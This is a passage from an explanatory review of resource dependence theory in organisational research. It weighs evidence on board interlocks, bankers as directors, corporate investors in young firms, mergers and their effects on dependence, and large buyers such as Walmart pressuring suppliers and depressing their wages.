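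Pfeffer (1972) tested this in *Size and Composition of Corporate Boards of Directors*, using a random sample of 80 nonfinancial corporations. Board size and the mix of directors varied systematically with measures of each corporation's need to coopt outsiders. He then used this pattern to estimate the best board for a firm with given needs. Firms whose boards were further from this estimate tended to perform worse than others in their industry.

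The result on performance is harder to interpret than the result on composition. An equation fitted to the boards of 80 firms describes a typical board, which may not be the best one. Poor performance might also cause an unusual board, if a firm in trouble gains or loses directors as a result.

Pfeffer's study at least compared firms, while most of the other early evidence compared whole industries. Pfeffer and Salancik reported in 1978 that competitors shared directors more often in concentrated industries, particularly those near an intermediate level of concentration. This fits the theory, because a tie to any one of hundreds of small competitors achieves little, while three or four large firms can watch each other without sharing directors. In 1983 the sociologist Ronald Burt found that director ties between industries also followed the pattern of dependence between them.

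Davis and Cobb object that a pattern across industries may not hold for the firms within them. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. They cite a 1950 study in which US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the US. Similarly, the car industry might share many directors with the steel industry because it buys so much steel, while the carmakers with steel executives on their boards buy very little of it.

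The evidence on competitors had a more basic problem, because the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids competing US firms to share directors. Zajac (1988), in *Interlocking Directorates as an Interorganizational Strategy*, re-examined the earlier data firm by firm and found that the industry codes were very broad. The code for chemicals covered DuPont, the drug company Merck, the soap maker Procter & Gamble, the cosmetics company Avon and the paint maker Sherwin-Williams. A director who sat on the boards of Merck and Avon would therefore have counted as a tie between competitors.

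Davis and Cobb conclude that there were no true interlocks between competitors. This is slightly too strong as a general rule, since seven directors resigned from US company boards in 2022 after the Justice Department raised concerns under the Clayton Act, which restricts such interlocks. But their finding removes most of the support for the claim that firms manage competitors by sharing directors with them.

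Firms may legally share directors with their suppliers, customers and banks, so resource dependence theory should predict these ties better. Yet according to a 1996 study by Davis, they were also rare by the 1990s. Executives tended to think it was a bad idea to coopt a supplier with a board seat, because directors have a legal duty of loyalty to the company on whose board they sit. A steel executive on a carmaker's board would have to help the carmaker get cheaper steel, and would also learn what the carmaker was willing to pay.

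Pfeffer and Salancik could reply that buying from a second steel supplier constrains a firm less than putting a steel executive on its board. That is a fair defence, but it is open to Nienhüser's complaint about the catalogue of responses. It also means that the absence of suppliers from a board is not evidence for or against the theory.

Later research has found more support for a looser version of the prediction. Wry and colleagues, citing a 2009 review by Amy Hillman and two co-authors, describe the theory's hypotheses about interlocks as largely supported, and a meta-analysis by Drees and Heugens is also broadly favourable. A 2000 study by Hillman and other colleagues found that US airlines appointed different kinds of outside directors after the government deregulated the industry.

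This supports the idea that firms choose directors for the knowledge and contacts they currently need. But these directors don't have to represent anyone the firm depends on. A retired banker can explain the bond market to a firm without having any bank's interests to protect. So a board's membership can closely reflect what the firm depends on even when no outside party has gained control.

### Why bankers join

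Researchers have more evidence on bankers than on any other kind of director, partly because loans leave records. A firm might invite a banker onto its board hoping to get credit more easily, or a bank might ask for the seat to monitor its loan. Researchers can't tell from a list of directors whether the firm is trying to influence the bank or the bank is trying to influence the firm.

Mizruchi and Stearns (1988), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Formation of Interlocking Directorates*, looked at what happened to industrial corporations before they appointed someone from a financial institution to their boards. They applied event-history analysis, which estimates how a firm's circumstances change the chance of an event, to data from 1956 to 1983. Appointments tended to follow falling solvency and falling profit rates. They also tended to follow a growing need for capital when interest rates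 were falling or the economy was contracting.

These findings fit the theory, since the firms appointed financiers when they had more reason to care about finance, but they do not show who wanted the appointments. When a firm's solvency falls, its managers have more reason to want a friendly lender, but its lenders also have more reason to monitor the managers. In a further study, Stearns and Mizruchi (1993) linked bankers on the board to how much firms borrowed. According to *Financial Expertise of Directors* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2007), Stearns and Mizruchi took this as a sign that firms hire such directors for their knowledge of debt markets. If so, the firm's plan to borrow explains the banker's appointment, and the banker may not have influenced the plan.

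Another way to learn the purpose of a tie between two firms is to see whether they restore it after it breaks by accident. Directors die and retire for reasons unrelated to relations between the firms. If the firms were using a shared director to coordinate with each other, they should find a replacement, but they have no particular reason to if the director was there because of personal standing or friendships. *Interpreting Corporate Interlocks from Broken Ties* applies this reasoning to a dispute over whether interlocks connect organisations or simply reflect an upper class whose members know one another.

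Donald Palmer, who did much of this work in the 1980s, found that firms restored only a minority of accidentally broken ties. This suggests that most interlocks were not channels for formal coordination between two particular companies. Stearns and Mizruchi objected in 1986 that this test is too strict. A firm that loses a director from one bank can keep its link to lenders by appointing someone from another bank, but a researcher counting ties between pairs of companies would record the original tie as broken and not restored.

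A replacement from a different bank is the more interesting result for the theory. It would mean that the firm needs access to credit in general and can choose among several lenders, so no single lender has much power over it.

A lender must also want the seat. Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan found that banker-directors were less common at small firms, firms with volatile fortunes and firms in distress. One reason is that a US court can move a bank's claim behind those of other creditors if the bank helped to run a borrower that later went bankrupt. This risk discourages bankers from joining the boards of the firms that may need them most.

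This seems to conflict with Mizruchi and Stearns, who found that falling solvency made an appointment more likely. But they followed changes within firms over time, and a large corporation can become much less solvent without coming close to bankruptcy. Their category of financial institutions was also wider than commercial banks, and most of their data came from earlier decades. I think both findings could well be right. The prediction that boards mirror dependence would still be incomplete, because small and volatile firms probably depend on their banks more than large and stable ones do, and a resource holder can turn down a board seat.

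### What bankers do on boards

Güner and colleagues collected the backgrounds of the directors of 282 large US companies between 1988 and 2001 to see whether bankers on the board changed what firms did. They first measured how closely firms' investment followed their cash flow, because a firm has to cut investment in a bad year unless it can easily borrow. In their baseline case, an extra dollar of cash flow was associated with 36 cents of extra investment, compared with 24 cents when a commercial banker was on the board.

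Güner and colleagues found that bankers on the board made a clear difference only at firms that already had easy access to capital. If the bankers were benefiting firms by helping them pay for worthwhile projects they could not otherwise afford, the effect should have been largest at firms that had trouble raising money.

The loans themselves showed a similar pattern. Using 1,288 loans, and adjusting for the size of the firm and many other features, they estimated that loans were $347 million larger when a commercial banker sat on the board. They then looked separately at directors whose own bank was among the lenders:

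| Borrower | Estimated increase in loan size when a director's own bank was lending |
|---|---|
| Firms with easy access to capital | $911 million |
| Firms short of capital | $213 million |

The firms with easy access to finance that borrowed from a director's bank did not seem to have unusually good uses for the money. Investors thought their prospects were worse than those of other firms in the same industry. Their return on assets relative to the industry's fell by 1.7 percentage points from the year before the loan to the year after. But the loans did not make them more likely to default. Banks find a large loan to a safe customer attractive even if the customer spends it badly, so Güner and colleagues conclude that bankers used their board seats to increase lending, mainly to the benefit of creditors. The published 2008 version has the same main findings.

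Some of these estimates are imprecise. When Güner and colleagues compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference in loan size was larger but no longer statistically significant. They also could not clearly tell whether directors whose own bank was lending affected loan size differently from other bankers. The result for investment is stronger, because directors whose banks had lent to the firm affected it significantly more than other bankers did.

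A firm might also appoint a banker because it already plans to borrow, as Stearns and Mizruchi thought. Güner and colleagues addressed this problem by using a banking crisis. Many US banks got into trouble from the late 1970s, and executives of failed banks became less attractive as directors. Firms that happened to fill more of their board seats between 1976 and 1985 therefore ended up with fewer bankers. Because directors tend to stay for years, these firms still had fewer bankers in the 1990s, but those directors had been appointed too early to have been chosen with the firm's 1990s borrowing in mind.

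Using only this source of variation, they again found that investment followed cash flow less closely at firms with more bankers, although the result was only marginally significant. Appointments made between 1966 and 1975, before the crisis, did not show this pattern. This is reasonably good evidence that bankers change what firms do. The evidence about whom they serve is weaker, because it depends on the comparisons of loans and later performance, which the variation from the banking crisis does not strengthen.

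Kroszner and Strahan (2001), in *Throwing Good Money After Bad?*, take a more favorable view of American bankers. They also found that the firms borrowing from a bank with a seat on their board were large and stable, but the terms were similar to those other firms got. They think bankers mostly avoid boards where their loyalties to the bank and the firm would conflict. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because a bank can charge the ordinary rate and still profit from lending a firm more than it can use well. They differ somewhat on price. In Güner and colleagues' simple averages, loans from a director's own bank cost more than loans to firms with no commercial banker on the board.

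Investment bankers, who advise on takeovers and sell bonds, raise similar doubts. When firms with an investment banker on the board bid for another company, their shares lost 1% more in the five days around the bid than those of other bidders. Such firms generally paid lower fees to sell securities, but not when the director's own bank handled the sale. Güner and colleagues had no equivalent of the banking crisis to use here, so firms prone to bad acquisitions may have been more likely to appoint investment bankers.

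Their data also help make sense of Davis's claim that firms rarely had their own bankers on the board. A commercial banker sat on the board in 27% of the company-years they studied, but only about a fifth of these cases involved a bank that had lent to the firm. A known lender therefore had a seat in roughly 6% of company-years. This is probably an undercount, because the loan records are incomplete before 1988, but the firm's own lenders were still uncommon on boards.

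Firms seem to change how they invest, at least partly, after a banker leaves the board. Over the period, boards lost their last commercial banker in 93 cases, and boards without one gained one in 55. Güner and colleagues therefore relied heavily on departures when they compared each firm with itself. If firms had permanently adopted the bankers' approach, their investment after a departure would have looked the same as before, and the estimated effect would have shrunk towards zero. The estimate did shrink, but the effect was still detectable.

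So at least part of the influence probably ended when the banker left. This looks like a change in the firm's coalition that lasted as long as the banker stayed. It isn't strictly accommodation, since the banker sat on the board and helped make the decisions. Reporting arrivals and departures separately would be a much better test, but Güner and colleagues did not do so.

Giving a resource holder a board seat can also damage relations with it. Gulati and Westphal (1999) found that a shared director could make two firms more likely to form an alliance if the chief executive and outside directors worked together on strategy, but less likely if the board mainly policed the chief executive, which bred distrust. The usual argument for cooptation assumes that a director will come to sympathise with the firm, but a director who spends years quarrelling with its chief executive may take a poor opinion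 of it back to the other company.

### Investors in young firms

A large company with a banker on its board can usually borrow from other lenders, but a young firm may have no sales and only one or two investors. Venture capitalists often require a board seat as a condition of investing. Giving them one is a form of cooptation, but the founders may have little choice, and an investor who can refuse the next round of funding has real power over the firm.

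A firm that takes money from an established company in its own industry also risks having the investor copy its product. In *Swimming with Sharks* (2008), Riitta Katila, Jeff Rosenberger and Kathleen Eisenhardt used 25 years of data on corporate investments in five US industries to study when young technology firms accept this risk. Firms were more likely to take the money when they needed things that established companies were especially able to provide, such as manufacturing and large amounts of finance. They were also more likely to take it when they could protect themselves by keeping the technology secret or waiting until it was further developed.

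Emerson's rule predicts the first result. The second shows that even a very dependent firm can have some influence over the terms. Waiting is a particularly easy defence if the firm has enough money. A young firm that has to take a corporate investment before it has anything working gives the investor a chance to learn the idea while it is still easy to copy. The problem is more complicated when the investor is also a supplier and a competitor, as Microsoft has been for OpenAI.

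The type of investor also seems to affect what a young firm produces. In 2015, Emily Pahnke, Katila and Eisenhardt studied US firms that made devices for minimally invasive surgery and got money from venture capitalists, established corporations and government agencies. They argued that, along with its money, each kind of funder passes on its own ideas about how to work. A venture capital fund has to return money to its own investors within a fixed number of years, so it pushes for quick growth. A corporation has other departments to consult, and an agency cares more about the science.

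In the study, innovation, measured by both patents and products, differed according to who had funded the firm. This goes further than the evidence on bankers, because what a device maker develops is closer to its basic purpose than how much it borrows. However, funders and firms choose each other. Founders who want to sell a device within five years will look for a venture capitalist, while founders who mainly want to do research may prefer a grant. Their firms would then produce different things even if neither funder ever gave an opinion.

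## Mergers and joint ventures as ways to reduce dependence

A firm that cannot win over a resource holder with a board seat can try to buy it. This is the most binding way to deal with a dependence, because an acquisition is harder to undo than a board appointment. Pfeffer and Salancik nevertheless thought that managers often merged to manage dependence, and according to Davis and Cobb, they argued that the results might do little for consumers or shareholders. If managers buy companies mainly to escape outside control, and accept lower profits to do so, outsiders have constrained the firm without changing what its managers want.

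### What each kind of merger does to dependence

A vertical merger, in which a firm buys a supplier or a customer, removes the other party's discretion. A brewery that buys the only bottle maker in its region needs as many bottles as before, but the bottle maker can no longer refuse to sell them. Pfeffer and Salancik called this absorbing the dependence.

A merger between competitors, called a horizontal merger, raises concentration. If two of the region's four breweries merge, the bottle maker has three possible customers instead of four. The merged brewery still needs bottles, but the bottle maker now depends more on its business, so the brewery can bargain for a better price.

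Diversification makes any one exchange less important to the company as a whole. Suppose a supermarket chain buys 40% of a brewery's beer. If the brewery acquires a hotel business with the same sales as its own, the supermarket chain accounts for only 20% of the combined company's sales. The beer business still depends on the chain as much as before, but the company as a whole has a better chance of surviving the loss of that customer.

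Antitrust law has often restricted which kinds of merger firms could use. Davis and Cobb describe how the Sherman Act of 1890 and later rulings limited purchases of competitors, and how further restrictions left US firms in the 1960s and 1970s with few options except diversification. Enforcement relaxed in the 1980s. During that decade, buyers took over nearly a third of the largest US companies (the 1980 Fortune 500), and diversified firms were especially likely targets. Diversification had made these firms less dependent on any one customer or supplier, but it did not protect their managers from shareholders willing to sell.

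### Mergers and trade between industries

If firms merge to manage dependence, they should merge mostly with firms in the industries they trade with. Pfeffer (1972), in *Merger as a response to organizational interdependence*, tested this on US manufacturers. According to *Finkelstein 1997* (2019), a set of reading notes on a later replication, he used 854 large mergers completed between 1948 and 1969. For each industry, he compared how its mergers and its 1947 trade were divided among industries. The two were significantly correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.31 to 0.97 across industries.

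Pfeffer compared shares of mergers, not numbers, so a stock market boom that raised the total would not have affected his result. But he included mergers between firms in the same industry. With only 20 broad industries, firms in an industry may do much of their trade, and many of their mergers, with each other. On a graph of one industry's trade and mergers with each of the 20, the point for the industry itself would then lie far above and to the right of the rest. That point could produce a high correlation even if the other 19 showed no pattern. Many mergers within an industry also join competitors, which may not trade with each other.

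Finkelstein (1997), in *Interindustry merger patterns and resource dependence*, repeated the study with better methods. He again found a significant link between trade and mergers, but its explanatory power was "greatly diminished". According to the reading notes, much of the drop was due to mergers within industries, which had inflated the effect about 2.5 times when the data were divided into 20 industries and more than three times when they were divided into 51 narrower ones.

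Finkelstein also compared mergers with trade from around the same years, over eight periods ending in 1992. The link was significant in five, but trade explained only a small part of the variation in mergers. There was some sign that the link was weaker between 1962 and 1974, when the courts were strictest about vertical and horizontal mergers, and some of the strongest results came from the three periods after 1976. This is consistent with the theory, since a dependent firm that can't legally buy its supplier has to manage its dependence another way. But it also makes the mergers of 1962 to 1974 a poor guide to how much firms wanted to merge.

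Pfeffer and Salancik reported early evidence that joint ventures, like mergers within an industry, were most common in industries with intermediate levels of concentration. They gave the same explanation as for competitors sharing directors, that a tie is most useful where competitors are few enough to matter but too many to coordinate without one. Antitrust authorities are also likely to block mergers in an industry that is already concentrated.

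Wry and colleagues point out that economists would usually explain joint ventures by the need to share risk or raise capital for expensive projects. Moderately concentrated industries may have more such projects. The evidence also compares industries rather than individual firms, so, as with the early evidence on shared directors, the firms forming the ventures may not be the ones with the problem that the ventures are supposed to solve.

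### Why the weakest firms seldom merge their way out

Pfeffer and Salancik treated "interdependence" as a single concept. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, objected that it combined power imbalance (the difference between two parties' dependence on each other) with mutual dependence (the sum). They argued that these have opposite effects on whether a firm can merge with a company it depends on. Among US public companies from 1985 to 2000, mutual dependence was a key driver of mergers between industries, and power imbalance was an obstacle to them.

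The distinction leads to some odd predictions. The first row below describes the supplier from the earlier example, which sells 40% of its output to a buyer that gets 10% of its inputs from the supplier. The other rows are variations on that example.

| Supplier's dependence on buyer | Buyer's dependence on supplier | Power imbalance | Mutual dependence | Chance of a merger, compared with the first pair |
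|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 50 | – |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | Higher |
| 70 | 40 | 30 | 110 | Higher |
| 45 | 5 | 40 | 50 | Lower |

In the last row, a merger is less likely even though the supplier depends on the buyer more than it did at the start and so has a stronger reason to merge. In the second row, a merger is more likely even though the supplier depends on the buyer less. Predictions based only on the supplier's dependence would therefore be wrong in both cases.

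A merger requires both firms to agree. Gulati and Sytch summarise Casciaro and Piskorski's argument as distinguishing the motivation to merge from the ability to do so. Both power imbalance and mutual dependence give the weaker firm a motive to merge, but mutual dependence also helps it overcome the stronger firm's resistance. For example, a buyer that can already dictate prices would have to pay to acquire a supplier that already gives it favourable terms. The supplier can threaten to stop delivering, but this would hurt the supplier far more than the buyer. If the buyer also relied heavily on the supplier, a breakdown would seriously harm both firms, and the buyer would have its own reason to make the relationship permanent.

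The firms that most need to merge with a resource holder to escape their dependence on it are often the least able to. Mergers are therefore a biased sample of how firms respond to dependence, because they leave out many of the most dependent firms.

Casciaro and Piskorski's result is important for the theory, but an economist could accept it without believing that managers care about power. Suppose the buyer's advantage is worth $10 million a year in lower prices. A merger would shift that $10 million from the buyer's side to the supplier's, so no purchase price would leave both sets of owners better off. Both can gain only if the merger creates new value, such as by preventing interruptions, which cost the most where each side relies heavily on the other. On this view, mutual dependence promotes mergers by making them profitable, while power imbalance does not, since it only affects who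 gets the money.

Some evidence suggests that power imbalance also affects the total amount of money two firms have to share. In a separate study in *Social Forces*, Piskorski and Casciaro argued that an unequal relationship seems unfair to the weaker firm, which leads the two to trade less, and that this effect grows with mutual dependence. Suppose two equal firms would split $100 million evenly. If one becomes strong enough to take 80%, but resentment reduces the total to $50 million, the stronger firm gets $40 million instead of the $50 million it would have received as an equal. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported the prediction that a stronger firm can earn less than it would as an equal.

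Some strong firms that refuse to merge may be giving up profit to keep their advantage, as Pfeffer and Salancik would expect of managers who prefer power over profit. But the managers may not have noticed the lost profit.

### Transaction costs and Fisher Body

The main rival explanation of vertical mergers is transaction-cost economics, which developed from the work of Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson. In this theory, two firms merge when contracting with each other costs more than doing the same work inside one company. The standard example is General Motors, which bought a majority of its car-body supplier, Fisher Body, in 1919 and the rest in 1926.

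Suppose Fisher Body spends $10 million on presses and dies that fit only General Motors' cars. General Motors can then insist on a lower price, because the dies are worth little to anyone else. Once General Motors has designed its cars around Fisher Body's products, Fisher Body can also insist on a higher price, because no other supplier could make them in time. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A contract can reduce it, but no contract covers everything that might happen over ten years, and firms that expect to be held up will invest too little. A company that owns both businesses has much less reason to worry about being held up. Economists have usually described General Motors as the victim, though Coase and others later disputed that Fisher Body had ever exploited it.

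Resource dependence theory explains the same purchase by the carmaker's dependence on Fisher Body. Nienhüser notes that both this theory and transaction-cost economics trace the problem to uncertainty combined with dependence on specific resources. They differ more on what happens to badly organised firms. In transaction-cost economics, competition eventually eliminates these firms, so the arrangements that survive should be efficient. Resource dependence theory assumes "a lot more slippage", as Scott and Davis put it, so large firms in particular can keep doing what suits their managers.

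Both theories predict that mergers will follow supply links, and very good evidence supports this. Ahern and Harford (2014), in *The Importance of Industry Links in Merger Waves*, mapped the trade between 471 US industries and compared it with 51,002 mergers from 1986 to 2010. About 61% of the mergers joined firms from different industries, and all of these fell within 6% of the possible pairs of industries. Pairs with no meaningful trade averaged 0.11 mergers over the period, while strongly connected pairs averaged 12.5. Because mergers might create trade between industries, Ahern and Harford also ran their tests with trade figures from 1982, before any of the mergers.

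This effect is much larger than Finkelstein's study would suggest, but the two findings are compatible. Ahern and Harford compare the most connected pairs with the many that barely trade, whereas Finkelstein asked how much of the overall variation in mergers could be explained by trade. A strong supply link may make a merger far more likely even if other factors explain most of the choice of partner.

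Ahern and Harford think their evidence fits a transaction-cost explanation. Mergers between industries were more common where spending on research and development was higher, and research spending strengthened the effect of supply links. It is hard to write a full contract for a product that nobody has invented yet, so hold-up should be a bigger risk in research-heavy industries. But a firm that relies on a supplier's unfinished research also has trouble finding a substitute, so resource dependence theory predicts the same pattern. Ahern and Harford do not claim that they can separate the possible motives for vertical mergers.

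### What would separate the two accounts

A better test would use cases where the two theories' predictions differ. A manufacturer that buys a standard metal from one of three sellers has made no special investment in any of them. Under transaction-cost economics, it has little reason to merge with a seller, but under resource dependence theory, it has a strong one. Researchers could also look for acquisitions that made a firm less dependent on other firms but less profitable, which would be hard to explain by efficiency.

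Schildt, Laamanen and Keil (2010), in *Mergers and acquisitions as a response to intra-industry dependence*, tried to isolate the effect of dependence on mergers within an industry, which might also be explained by economies of scale or scope from combining similar resources. They found that overlap between two firms' technologies had less effect on mergers if the firms already had alliance ties. This fits the idea that overlap creates a dependence, because an alliance may already have dealt with it. It is less clear why an earlier alliance would make economies of scale less attractive.

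Some acquisitions give a firm access to new suppliers without the firm having to buy one. Cen, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *Acquiring Supplier Networks*, studied US mergers from 2007 to 2020 and found that firms in unrelated industries were more likely to merge if they imported similar inputs. The effect was stronger when trade policy was uncertain. After the merger, the acquirer quickly began to buy from the target's established suppliers and relied less on distant suppliers.

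Hold-up between the acquirer and the target can't easily explain these purchases, because the two firms were not customer and supplier. The acquirer was paying for alternatives, which make a firm less dependent under Emerson's rule. But Cen and colleagues also found that the target's competitors bought less from the shared suppliers afterwards, so some acquirers may have wanted to cut those competitors off.

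Using data on individual US plants, Blonigen and Pierce found in *Evidence for the Effects of Mergers on Market Power and Efficiency* that mergers raised average markups, the gap between price and cost, but had little effect on the plants' productivity. Amorim Cabaço (2025) found in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions in the United States* that merger announcements raised the share prices of both acquirers and their competitors. The rise in competitors' share prices is more consistent with weaker competition than with greater efficiency, because a more efficient rival would usually hurt them.

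Both studies support the view that mergers increase power, although neither provides much evidence about vertical mergers. They give less support to the claim that managers choose power over profit. If markups and the acquirer's share price both rise, shareholders are gaining from the power too, and managers could be seeking control over suppliers and customers as a way to increase profit.

### How customers and suppliers respond

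Customers and suppliers may react to a merger, although the theory usually treats the merger as the final step. An advertiser that divides its business between two agencies can use each as leverage against the other, but loses that leverage if they merge. Rogan and Greve (2015), in *Resource Dependence Dynamics*, predicted that these shared clients would respond by withdrawing, and found that mergers between advertising agencies did trigger such reactions, which varied with the characteristics of the agency and the client.

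The merger left the agencies' shared clients with one fewer alternative, and the clients reduced their dependence by going elsewhere. A client might also leave because the merged agency now works for one of its competitors, or because the people it liked have lost their jobs. So a merger that should have increased the agencies' power over a client can instead lose them the client.

Suppliers with no other large customers cannot so easily leave customers that merge. Bhattacharyya and Nain (2011), in *Horizontal acquisitions and buying power*, used US data from 1984 to 2003 to study supplier industries after a burst of mergers among their customers. In the following three years, prices fell by up to 3.6% more in supplier industries that depended heavily on the merging industry than in those that did not. Cash-flow margins in the dependent industries were also about 3% lower. The two groups'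 prices had moved together before the mergers, which makes it less likely that the dependent industries were in decline anyway.

Suppliers' prices could also have fallen because the merged customers had become more efficient and needed fewer inputs. To check this, Bhattacharyya and Nain compared supplier industries with few firms to those with many, and found that prices fell further in the concentrated ones. Concentrated suppliers had probably been charging more than a competitive price and so had more to lose, even though they should be better at resisting pressure. Greater efficiency among customers would not obviously affect these suppliers most, so the pattern suggests that the mergers increased customers' bargaining power.

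Some suppliers merged after their customers did. Bhattacharyya and Nain found more mergers within supplier industries when their main customers had merged heavily over the previous four years. They found no significant relationship in the other direction. When the department store groups Federated and May planned to combine in 2005, The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal might lead clothing makers to merge so they could stand up to such large customers.

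Ahern and Harford also found that mergers spread along supply links, reaching closely connected industries after about a year and distant ones after two or three. They differ somewhat from Bhattacharyya and Nain on the direction, because in their data mergers among suppliers had a larger and faster effect than mergers among customers. They counted all kinds of mergers, while Bhattacharyya and Nain counted only those within an industry, which may explain some of the difference. A common cause, such as falling demand for the final product, could also push both industries to consolidate at different speeds. The evidence that mergers spread is therefore better than the evidence about which industry is reacting to the other.

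If suppliers merge in response to their customers' merger, the customers lose some of their added bargaining power after a few years, because they then face larger suppliers. Even if the power imbalance returns to its original level, the two industries depend on each other more than before, because firms in each have fewer trading partners to choose from.

### Whether merging makes firms freer

*Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens, 2013) is a meta-analysis of earlier tests of the theory. The number of tests is 157 in the published abstract and 147 in the accepted manuscript. Drees and Heugens averaged the correlations from these studies, giving more weight to larger samples. They then used the averages to estimate how dependence, the various arrangements, autonomy and performance were related, adjusting for factors such as the organisation's size and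 age.

This is more evidence than one might expect from the few tests of the theory that Wry and colleagues found. Besides the 88 tests, they counted 48 articles that made an empirical contribution to the theory and 22 that made a theoretical one. Such work was most common in the early 1990s. Drees and Heugens found more because they included any study that reported a relevant correlation, even if its main subject was something else. Many of their results therefore come from researchers who were not trying to test the theory and so should be less prone to favour it.

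The table gives the accepted manuscript's estimates. In-sourcing means that a firm starts to make something it used to buy.

| Arrangement | Link from dependence to the arrangement | Link from the arrangement to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking directorates | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Alliances | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Joint ventures | 0.07 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| In-sourcing | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 0.09 | 0.00 (not significant) |

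The links from dependence all have the predicted sign, but they are small. A coefficient of 0.09 means that when dependence is one standard deviation higher, mergers are only 0.09 of a standard deviation higher. Drees and Heugens point out that other major theories of organisations do about as well. The true effects may be somewhat larger, because many studies measure dependence crudely. A dependent firm can also choose among several responses, so no single response should correlate very strongly with dependence.

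They found that power imbalance and mutual dependence had the same average correlation, 0.10, with forming arrangements. This appears to conflict with Casciaro and Piskorski's finding that the two had opposite effects. But the averages cover every kind of arrangement, while Casciaro and Piskorski's argument concerns only mergers, where the stronger party has to give up its separate position. A powerful buyer might agree to an alliance with a supplier it would never merge with. Casciaro and Piskorski's finding still needs to be replicated in a study of mergers alone.

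The results for autonomy give less support to the theory's account of mergers. Firms with more alliances and interlocking directorates had more autonomy, but joint ventures and mergers made no difference once Drees and Heugens adjusted for other factors. Even before adjustment, their correlations with autonomy were only 0.05 and 0.06, respectively. Drees and Heugens had expected a weaker effect for arrangements that involve ownership, because a firm cannot easily move its money elsewhere. Buying a supplier also ties the firm to that supplier when a better one comes along.

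A correlation across firms cannot rule out other explanations for these results. The firms that merge may have the least autonomy to begin with, so a merger could help them and still leave them no freer than average. Autonomous firms may also find it easier to attract alliance partners, in which case the autonomy came first. Drees and Heugens also report that mergers improved performance through their effect on autonomy, which is difficult to reconcile with their estimate that mergers had no effect on autonomy.

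The study found that after new US merger guidelines in 1992, dependence became more closely linked to less binding arrangements such as interlocking directorates, alliances and joint ventures. The link between dependence and mergers did not significantly weaken, although the abstract describes firms as fleeing from mergers. Dependent firms seem to have added other arrangements while continuing to merge about as much as before, even though mergers had become less profitable.

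## Walmart, carmakers and the priorities of their suppliers

A firm that cannot merge with its largest customer may have to keep selling on that customer's terms. Those terms are probably more demanding when the customer could easily buy elsewhere. Walmart, the largest retailer in the United States, can replace most of its suppliers. Carmakers often can't replace theirs, because a part designed for one model may come from a single factory, and the assembly line stops if the part runs out.

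### What Walmart asks for besides low prices

Even very large companies depend on Walmart for much of their revenue. Walmart accounts for about 15% of Procter & Gamble's sales, about a fifth of General Mills's and about a quarter of Clorox's, according to their recent annual reports. Procter & Gamble's sales to Walmart come to roughly $13 billion a year, or about 2% of Walmart's revenue. The 2% figure slightly understates Walmart's dependence on Procter & Gamble, because shoppers who could not find Tide or Pampers might go to another store, a protection that a small maker of plastic storage boxes lacks.

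In 2003 Walmart told its 100 largest suppliers to put radio tags on cases and pallets by January 2005, so that it could track goods through its warehouses without anyone scanning them. The suppliers had to pay for the tags, while Walmart expected to get most of the savings. Many suppliers stuck tags on goods bound for Walmart just before loading them and made no use of the data themselves, a practice the industry called "slap and ship". This was almost pure accommodation, since suppliers did only what Walmart could see. By the end of the decade Walmart had largely stopped pressing for tags on cases and pallets, though it later required them on individual items such as clothing.

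A demand about packaging had a more lasting effect. In 2007 Walmart announced that by May 2008 its US stores would sell only concentrated liquid laundry detergent, which comes in smaller bottles. Manufacturers already knew how to make it, and it saved them water, plastic and freight. But a company that switched alone risked looking like worse value next to its rivals' bigger bottles. Walmart removed this risk by making all of them switch at about the same time. The smaller bottles stayed because they served a goal the manufacturers already had. Former federal contractors may have kept their better methods of choosing applicants for much the same reason.

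Walmart had less success when it tried to make suppliers pay for tariffs. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the company had asked some Chinese manufacturers to cut prices by as much as 10% for each round of President Trump's new tariffs. Few agreed, and some had such small profit margins that the cut would have made them sell at a loss. China's Ministry of Commerce then summoned Walmart to explain itself. In late April the South China Morning Post reported that Walmart had told some suppliers to resume shipments and that the American side would bear the tariffs. In May Trump also told Walmart to "eat the tariffs" instead of raising prices.

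Two of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for compliance were missing here. Many of the manufacturers could not afford to do what Walmart asked, and their own government, on which they also depended, objected to it. The parties' power to make each other pay changed, but nothing suggests that the manufacturers' goals did.

Suppliers seldom leave Walmart voluntarily, but the lawnmower maker Snapper did in 2002, when Walmart accounted for nearly a fifth of its business. Its chief executive, Jim Wier, thought that staying would push Snapper into making cheaper mowers and harm the independent dealers who sold most of its other mowers. Together, these dealers sold far more of Snapper's mowers than Walmart did. Wier was therefore siding with the resource holders that Snapper needed most, though the firm also appeared to be giving up sales to protect a goal of its own.

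### What large buyers do to wages and profits

Since 1978, US listed companies have had to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of their revenue. *Wage Stagnation and Buyer Power* (2018), by the sociologist Nathan Wilmers, used these disclosures to study what happens to pay when a company comes to rely on large buyers. In an article for The Hill, Wilmers reported that a 10% increase in this reliance was associated with a 1.2% fall in wages.

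A company that decides to compete on low cost might both seek large buyers and cut wages, in which case the buyers would not have caused the cuts. Wilmers therefore also looked at mergers between buyers, which make suppliers more reliant on large customers without any decision by the suppliers. Wages also fell after these mergers, according to his summary in Equitable Growth's *The links between stagnating wages and buyer power in U.S. supply chains*. He told MIT Sloan that this happened at suppliers in manufacturing and logistics. He estimates that buyer power explains about 10% of the stagnation in wages at listed nonfinancial companies since the 1970s.

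This is fairly good evidence that buyers affect how suppliers treat their staff, but it is less clear that buyers want this effect. A retailer that demands a lower price may not care whether the supplier cuts wages, spending on machinery or profit to meet it. The supplier's managers may be pursuing the same goal as before with less money per sale. On the coalition view, however, the buyer has also gained influence over how the supplier divides its income, and the workforce has lost some of its influence.

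Wages also fell further the longer a relationship lasted. Wilmers thinks managers who work alongside their staff feel some obligation to share the firm's success with them, whereas an outside buyer rarely meets these workers. Wilmers (2019) suggests that antitrust authorities should consider how buyers' mergers affect suppliers' workers as well as consumer prices.

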